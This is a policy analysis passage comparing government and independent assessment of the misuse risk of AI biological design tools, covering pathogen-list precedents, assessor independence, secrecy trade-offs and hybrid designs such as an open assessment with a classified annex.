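The British assessment covers a much wider range of dangers, including floods, power cuts, pandemics and terrorism. The Cabinet Office coordinates it, and other departments assess the risks in their own areas. The government used to update all the risks together about every two years but now revises individual risks as circumstances change. This suits AI biological tools better than updating everything on a fixed date, provided that someone still compares all the risks from time to time.

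For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact. They estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters mostly from past events and scientific models. For malicious attacks, they combine intelligence about what attackers want and can do with an assessment of how vulnerable the targets are.

The 2023 edition looked two years ahead for malicious risks and five for the others. Its scale had bands for probabilities below 0.2%, from 0.2% to 1% and from 1% to 5%. These narrower bands suit rare attacks better than the single "remote chance" band on the British intelligence scale. But two years is too short a horizon for assessing the risk from a published model.

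The full assessment is secret, but since 2008 the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. It shows roughly how likely and how damaging officials think many kinds of attack would be, without revealing the intelligence. A government assessing AI tools could publish the same kind of information about categories of tool without naming individual ones.

In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The academy recommended using several scenarios for a risk instead of one, paying more attention to how one emergency can cause another, and involving more outside experts. It also thought decisions about preparing for a risk should depend more on the risk's impact and the country's readiness than on the risk's estimated likelihood.

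The COVID-19 pandemic showed the danger of relying on single scenarios. Before the pandemic, the government planned for severe influenza, while its scenario for a new infectious disease assumed up to about 100 deaths. Using a single worst case for an AI tool could fail in the same way. For example, assessors might assume that a lone amateur would misuse the tool, when the greater danger is an expert team combining it with other tools.

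### A recurring review with legal force

A 2002 US law requires the health and agriculture departments to review their lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, at least every two years. For human diseases, the health department has to consider how an agent affects health, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether vaccines and treatments work. The departments consult scientists and other agencies and publish proposed changes for comment.

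A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent generally has to register, accept inspections and submit its staff to security checks. Violations can lead to criminal charges. Laboratories must comply with the list whether or not they agree with it, so the review affects their work without anyone having to persuade a planner to read it.

Legal force also makes the list slow to change, even with a review every two years. In January 2016 the departments proposed removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. A year later they decided not to go ahead. They proposed the change again in January 2024 and completed it that December, almost nine years after the first proposal.

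The government can act faster when it sees an urgent danger. In November 2021 the health department added a category of laboratory-made coronavirus to the list with immediate effect and invited comments afterwards. A government could write similar rules for AI tools that allow a quick temporary measure after a serious finding and require a fuller process before the measure becomes permanent.

### What carries over to AI tools

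The case for a simple method is stronger for AI tools than it was for pathogens. DHS needed at least 5,448 probabilities for each agent's event tree. At that level of detail, the 57 tools scored in the Global Risk Index would require more than 310,000. DHS also ran a simpler analysis, which scored agents on several criteria and matched 75% to 80% of the priorities from the event trees. This agreement suggests that most of the extra complexity made little difference to the priorities. It does not prove that either method was right, because both could have relied on the same mistaken assumptions.

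Because attackers adapt, restricting one tool may do little if a similar one remains available. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of success with tool A, 9% with tool B and 5% with neither. If the government restricts only A, the group can switch to B, and its chance of success falls by one percentage point. If B were also unavailable, it would fall by five. Similar tools can appear quickly, as the open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 did. Assessors should compare a tool with the best alternative that would remain available, and repeat the comparison when a new one appears. The risk of switching is also a reason to favour measures such as DNA screening, which still help whichever tool attackers use.

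A timetable that suits pathogen assessments would be too slow for AI tools. A list of 28 pathogens can remain useful for years, but by the earlier estimate of how quickly assessments of AI tools go out of date, a four-year-old assessment would lack about 84% of the leading tools. Judgements about possible attackers may last longer, since a state's weapons programme usually changes more slowly than the software available to it. A government could therefore ask for a full intelligence review only once a year, and sooner if an agency learned of a new group or programme.

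Controls on physical samples also do not carry over well to AI models. Inspectors can check which pathogens a registered laboratory keeps, but they cannot find every copy of a published model. A developer could also fine-tune a listed tool and release it under another name. Legal duties would have to apply before release and cover tools by capability as well as by name.

Outside review is easier to arrange before a government has committed to a method. By the time the committee published *A Call for Change*, DHS had been using its event trees for two years and was extending them to other weapons. An assessor of AI tools could give a few independent scientists full access to a trial round, including the intelligence, and settle factual disputes with them before anyone acts on the ratings.

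## Government and independent assessment compared

Outside scientists can check a government's assessment of AI biological tools or carry out the assessment themselves. Many people would call the second approach independent assessment, though an assessor may be independent of ministers, the developers whose tools it rates, its funders, or the security agencies that hold information about threats. Few assessors are independent of all four, and those independent of the security agencies usually have to work without the agencies' evidence.

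### Independent of whom?

AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers control its budget and can redirect its work. It is publicly funded and does not depend on AI companies for money, though it still needs their agreement to test unreleased models. Being part of government also makes it easier for AISI to get information from the security agencies. When Halstead wrote in 2024, AISI was supporting work on biological tools but had published little about it, so outsiders could not judge the quality of that work.

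RAND started its recent report on if-then thresholds on its own initiative. Berke and colleagues say the money came from RAND's long-term investment fund and unrestricted gifts from seven donors. One gift was recommended by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. RAND states that its clients, donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Unrestricted gifts also let RAND choose its subjects, which protects its independence better than a grant for a named project would. But RAND does much other work for the US armed forces, so a foreign university may see it as close to the American security agencies regardless of who paid for a particular study.

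The US National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that mostly answer questions from government agencies. The agency pays and helps frame the question, but a committee of volunteers writes the answer and other experts review it before publication. NTI depends more on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded the exercise described in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), and Sentinel Bio funded *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Ministers cannot cancel NTI's six-monthly horizon scans, but the scans could end if NTI runs short of grants.

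| Assessor | Ministers | Developers | Funders | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Weak | Pays its own way but needs access | Weak, since ministers fund it | Works with them |
| RAND | Strong on studies it starts itself | Strong on biological tools | Fairly strong with unrestricted gifts | Has many defence clients |
| National Academies | Strong once a committee is at work | Good, if members declare interests | Sponsor helps frame the question | Varies by study |
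| NTI | Strong | Strong | Needs repeated grants | Strong, with little access to secrets |

An assessor that is independent of ministers can still depend on developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American brokerage industry funds and a government commission supervises. Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought such a body could be reasonable if the same commission supervised it. This model would be hard to copy for biological tools because most of their developers are university groups with no budget for fees.

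Some outside assessments only review the developer's own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this confirmation and lists it as one of three main functions of outside assessment. Outsiders examine how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Few developers of biological tools publish a risk assessment, so outsiders would usually have nothing to confirm.

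Dependence on developers can also push a rating up. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thought the leading AI companies had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

Outside assessors are also not very independent of one another. Coefficient Giving supported both the RAND report and, under its old name, the NTI exercise. Toby Webster of the Global Risk Index and Cassidy Nelson of CLTR both commented on Carter and Butchello's paper. Halstead thanked Nelson and two of her co-authors for comments on his proposal. Ritchie and colleagues cited the same CLTR team in suggesting that governments might start with literature-based assessments. A former White House homeland security adviser led the Harvard project that produced *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), and one of its contributors, Beth Cameron,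 also co-wrote the RAND report.

This is hard to avoid in a small field, and none of it is improper. But when several of these bodies make the same recommendation, a government should give it less weight than it would give several separate opinions.

### Does the state have to do it?

The argument for government assessment from secret information has three premises and a conclusion:

- The state holds the information about who might misuse a tool.
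- This information changes how the tools rank.
- The state cannot share it with outsiders.
- Therefore the state has to do the assessment.

The state no longer holds all the threat information. In September 2026, Anthropic published its five cases of worrying biological research, which anyone can now use without a security clearance. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) discussed them in an online national security magazine within weeks. However, the cases cover only one company's customers, and information about state weapons programmes still comes mainly from intelligence agencies.

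If a successful attack with either of two tools would do the same harm, secret intelligence about how often each actor attempts an attack can change which tool adds more risk only if each tool helps some actor more than the other tool does. Suppose tool C raises a weak group's chance of success by 0.001 and a strong actor's by 0.02, while tool D raises them by 0.002 and 0.1. D adds more risk than C however often each actor makes an attempt, because it helps both of them more.

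An assessor can find those pairs before asking the agencies anything. The 13 tools the Index rated red make 78 pairs, and nobody has published a count of how many depend on the rate of attempts. Those that do may be a minority, since the MITRE study found that specialised tools mostly help the same users, skilled scientists and states. AI agents could change this if they make some tools usable by novices but leave others difficult to use.

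Secret information can matter even when it does not change how tools rank, because a government may act on a tool only when its total risk is high enough. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models, similarly refers to classified information that may affect whether a model is safe to release. The premise is therefore plausible for some tools, but it does not justify treating every rating as if it depended on intelligence.

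Governments already share secret information with outside organisations, so the claim that they cannot is the weakest of the three. MITRE, a private non-profit, does classified work. The committee that reviewed the American bioterrorism assessment came from outside government, and it publicly criticised a secret document. In 2026, according to Axios, a White House directive required agencies to set up a programme for exchanging threat intelligence with frontier AI companies. A government willing to brief companies would need a special reason to refuse a research institute.

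However, an agency decides whom to clear and what to show them, and it can usually stop them from publishing what they learn. A cleared outsider therefore gives up much of the independence from security agencies that made an outsider attractive. Agencies can sometimes avoid this by sharing a conclusion instead of the evidence. In the earlier example of two tools, the ranking changed when a strong actor's attempts passed 0.004 a year. An agency could say whether the rate is above or below that threshold while revealing very little about its sources, but the assessors would have to trust the answer.

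The argument shows that the state has to contribute to the assessment, but not that it has to carry it out. The better reasons for putting a government in charge are its powers over developers and its ability to act on the result.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute still thought that, with only about five leading companies to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. This reasoning applies poorly to biological tools, because hundreds of groups develop them and RAND already has a method and people who have used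 it.

### Are outsiders more trustworthy?

Supporters of independent assessment expect scientists to trust it more than government assessment. That trust matters because developers know things that aren't in any paper, such as which published results nobody has managed to repeat. A biologist would probably tell a fellow scientist about an embarrassing failure or an unreleased model more readily than they would tell a government official. Experts suggested 196 tools to the Index's team, which at least shows that many will help outsiders, but nobody has tested whether they would have told a ministry less.

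Officials may find an independent assessment less credible than a government one. They have no duty to read a think tank's report, and they may suspect that an organization that raises money to reduce biological risk has an interest in finding risk. An independent assessor can partly address this suspicion by publishing how often it lowers a rating.

Independent assessors can more easily show that they are free from political pressure. By the middle of 2026, CAISI had lost two directors and stopped publishing its safety reports, and no minister could have imposed such changes on NTI. Independent assessors face other pressures. A foundation can change its priorities without answering to a legislature, and a think tank with large government contracts may hesitate to embarrass a client. But assessors have different funders, so if several of them rate the tools, the same pressure is unlikely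 to silence them all.

The National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences survived a change of government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the defence department to commission it, and it came out in March 2025, two months after President Trump had rescinded the order. Manlangit and colleagues describe the loss of the order as a material weakening of American policy on AI and biosecurity, but the committee already had its contract and finished the study. However, this was a single study, and no law or contract obliged anyone to commission the further studies that a recurring assessment needs.

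Whether outsiders can correct an assessment depends on what the assessor publishes, regardless of who employs it. Manlangit's team wanted to know which laws and policies cover the Index's protein-engineering tools, but it could not see which tools these were or check any of the Index's ratings. It had to build a substitute from Epoch AI's data. Of 361 models, it traced 103 to a country by the corresponding author's address, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. It then reviewed 18 laws, policies and guidance documents, none of which placed an enforceable duty on anyone before a design became physical material.

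Later accounts have also described the Index's results in stronger terms. The Index put 13 tools in a band called "recommended action". Chan's team calls the same tools "potentially dangerous", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as having "high misuse potential". Readers cannot tell which description fits best without knowing the tools.

### What a list would give away

A published list of red-rated tools would save a potential attacker a lot of work. The Index narrowed 1,131 tools to 13. By the earlier estimate, the reading and scoring for such a round take experts about 2,400 hours, half of the 4,800 hours for a full round. The list would most help someone who could run a tool, perhaps with an AI agent, but could not judge which one was worth using. An experienced scientist could probably work this out from the literature.

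The public version of the Index omits the names of all 57 tools it scored. Manlangit's team understood this as a deliberate precaution against an "infohazard", meaning information that could help someone do harm. The team took the same precaution when it published its code but withheld the files that link particular tools to risks. Halstead left specific misuses out of his own proposal and expected much of the research on the subject to remain unpublished or heavily redacted.

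Withholding names does not make the tools harder to get. Chan and colleagues report that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) have at least one open-source component, and most of the red ones are fully open source. Secrecy hides only which tools worry experts, and other researchers may reach similar conclusions and publish them. An assessor should therefore review each year whether a name is still worth withholding.

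RAND plans two tiers of access to its Risk Index Observatory. A public website will show general summaries and charts, while trusted governments will get the detailed dashboards and assessments. Zakaria adds that the team will also brief industry and researchers. The division is sensible, but it leaves RAND to decide which governments to trust. The leading tools come from 24 countries, and some of their governments will presumably not qualify.

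NTI has proposed a framework for controlling access to AI biological tools that combines levels of risk, matching tiers of access, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate. An assessor could control access to its findings in a similar way. It could publish the number of tools rated red in each category, tell DNA suppliers which kinds of order to watch for, and share the complete reasons for a rating only with the few officials who need them.

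### What secrecy costs

Mistakes last longer when few people can see them. If one rating in 20 depends on a misread paper, about three of the 57 tools have the wrong rating, and the people most likely to notice are the tools' developers. In the American bioterrorism assessment, the faulty formula for repeated attacks went unnoticed until an outside committee found it.

A developer who never learns of a red rating has no reason to change anything and may release a more capable version the same way. The assessor can avoid this by telling each developer its own tool's rating, sharing as much of the reasoning as is safe, and inviting a reply. This reveals little, because the developer already knows what it built. There are exceptions, such as a developer that works for a hostile state's military.

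The dispute over Executive Order 14409 shows another way government assessment can go wrong. The order set up a voluntary review of frontier models based on a secret test of hacking ability. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the review's framework, which the White House had finished in August. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary in name only. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with other governments.

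That last uncertainty affects America's allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that decisions about who may use the most advanced models were moving out of open politics and into national security. The same shift could do more damage with biological tools. If American officials rated a Danish university's tool red and kept the rating secret, the Danish government, which alone has authority over the university, would not know there was a problem.

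Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compared the order with the approval of drugs and vehicles. Drug and vehicle regulators publish at least some of their criteria, take comments on new rules and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. A company subject to a secret test cannot check it in any of these ways. But a drug regulator can publish its criteria without much danger, whereas a detailed test for dangerous biological designs might show people how to make them.

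Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise modelled on export controls, which use public measures such as processor speed to decide which chips need a licence. Officials could keep their detailed tests secret but publish a simple screen, so that developers at least know whether they are under review. Training compute would be a poor screen for biological tools. It would be better to use a list of categories and a few questions about what the model predicts and how its developers will release it.

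### Four ways to combine them

A government can commission an outside body to do the assessment. The British government, for example, could pay RAND Europe to produce a new round of the Index every year. The government would get an experienced team quickly, and the team could keep the right to publish its ratings without a minister's approval. The contract should run for a fixed term of several years, because a team that needs its contract renewed every year has a reason to please the government.

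Another possibility is a public assessment with a classified annex. An outside team or an AI institute would score the tools from public evidence, and cleared officials would add what the intelligence agencies know. Governments are used to this format. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that a 2026 US national security memorandum on AI is public but has a classified annex. The officials should record in the annex every rating they change, so that the public version can at least give the number of changes.

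A government could instead do the whole assessment itself and have a cleared panel audit it. The panel would choose a sample of ratings, read all the evidence behind them, and report on whether the method and the use of intelligence were sound. If eight members each spent ten eight-hour days a year on the audit, they would use 640 hours, about 13% of the 4,800 hours estimated for a full round. The panel has to be able to publish a short statement whose conclusions the agency cannot change, or outsiders will have no reason to trust it more than the assessment.

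Proposals to reform Executive Order 14409 would divide the work more elaborately. Under the order, the director of the NSA helps to set the secret benchmark and then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing between those two steps. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are non-profit institutions that work for government agencies under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and AI companies do not fund them.

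A centre would classify each model as over the threshold, under it or undetermined. It would send its methods and results to the NSA, whose director would still decide. When the US government buys cloud computing, outside assessors similarly test a service and an agency official accepts or rejects the risk. The "undetermined" category would be especially useful for biological tools, because assessors could say there was too little evidence instead of choosing amber by default.

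The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The later years' costs work out to between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. At that rate, testing the Index's 13 red tools would cost $9 million to $43 million, although the estimates are for large general-purpose models and most biological tools are much smaller. CAISI's whole budget is about $10 million, which is another reason to read about many tools and test only a few.

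These centres would be independent of developers but not of the security establishment, because the defence department, which includes the NSA, would fund them. Liu acknowledges that they are "not perfectly insulated" and that government auditors have criticised how agencies oversee them, but considers the arrangement a clear improvement on having one official both set and mark the test.

Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a US think tank, wants the government to consider biological and other dangerous capabilities, as well as hacking ability, when deciding which models the order covers. Even if it did, specialised tools would need their own rules, because the order's method assumes companies will bring their models to the government.

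Other plans would use private auditors. Third Way favours either CAISI or licensed verification organisations, which appear in drafts of two bills in Congress. Auditors that developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, so the Federation of American Scientists has separately proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. To cover biological tools, the clearinghouse would need funding from a government or foundation, because university groups could not afford the auditors.

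### Four hard cases

| | Open tool from a foreign university | Government's own tool | Sudden budget cut | Intelligence supports a rating, papers do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned outside body | Best placed to talk to the researchers | Would have to judge its client | Ends with the contract | Never sees the evidence |
| Open assessment, secret annex | Public part works well | Could bury the tool in the annex | Public part can continue elsewhere | Two different ratings |
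| Government assessment, cleared panel | Panel adds little | Best, if the panel can report to legislators | Panel has nothing to audit | Can check the sources |
| Research centre tests, agency decides | Can test the tool but gets no notice | Centre may have helped build it | Sponsor can cancel the work | Can test the capability |

If a foreign university releases the weights of a tool that the assessors rate red, no institutional design can recall the copies. The remaining options are to improve defences and to influence the next version. An outside body can write to the researchers as a colleague, and they may agree to restrict access next time. The same letter from a foreign defence ministry could look like a threat. A research centre could download the tool and test it without anyone's permission, which would help confirm the danger, but it would then need someone else to contact the researchers.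 The assessors should also tell the university's government, unless they have good reason not to.

**A tool built by the assessing government.** A defence laboratory might train a model on its own measurements of pathogens to design vaccines. The model could be among the most capable in the world, and people outside government might not know it exists. Even if officials disclosed the tool, a commissioned body would be reluctant to give its client a red rating. A research centre might have a conflict of interest because it worked on the tool. The cleared panel is the best choice, provided that it includes scientists from outside the defence department and can take a disagreement to the legislature. It should ask for a complete list of government tools each year, because officials could otherwise avoid an audit by not submitting a tool. Foreign governments would still be unable to check the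 panel's findings, and some would not trust them.

If a government suddenly halves an assessment's budget, the programme can keep about half its staff, who could still do two partial updates a year instead of a full round. A complete loss of funding is harder to survive. Suppose a foundation reconsiders a grant every two years and renews it 80% of the time, while a government programme has a 70% chance of surviving each four-year term. After eight years, the foundation's series has a 41% chance of still running and the government's has 49%. If the two have separate staff and money, and their chances of survival are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one is still running. This favours an open assessment with a secret annex, as long as someone other than the government pays for the open part and the scoring manual is public. If the government then withdrew its funding, the annex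 would stop but the record of what the tools can do would continue.

An intelligence report might suggest that a tool rated amber can do something much more dangerous than its developers have described. An outside body without clearances would leave the tool at amber, because the published literature would not support a higher rating. An annex that used the intelligence would list it as red, and officials would have two ratings with no way to explain the difference in public.

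A test could be far more informative than the report. Suppose the literature gives a 10% chance that the tool has the capability, and the report is three times as likely if the tool has the capability as if it does not. The report then raises the chance to 25%. Suppose a research centre then runs a safe test that detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the chance to about 86%, and a negative one lowers it to about 3%. The government could also tell the developers the test result without mentioning the report.

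Testing would not help if the report were about a person rather than the tool, for example if it said that a weapons scientist had begun using it. The capability score should then stay the same, and the agencies should revise their estimate of how often that actor might attempt an attack. A cleared panel could check how many separate sources support the report and whether the scientist has a plausible civilian use for the tool. If the government acts before the panel finishes, it could choose a measure that public evidence can justify, such as stricter screening of DNA orders.
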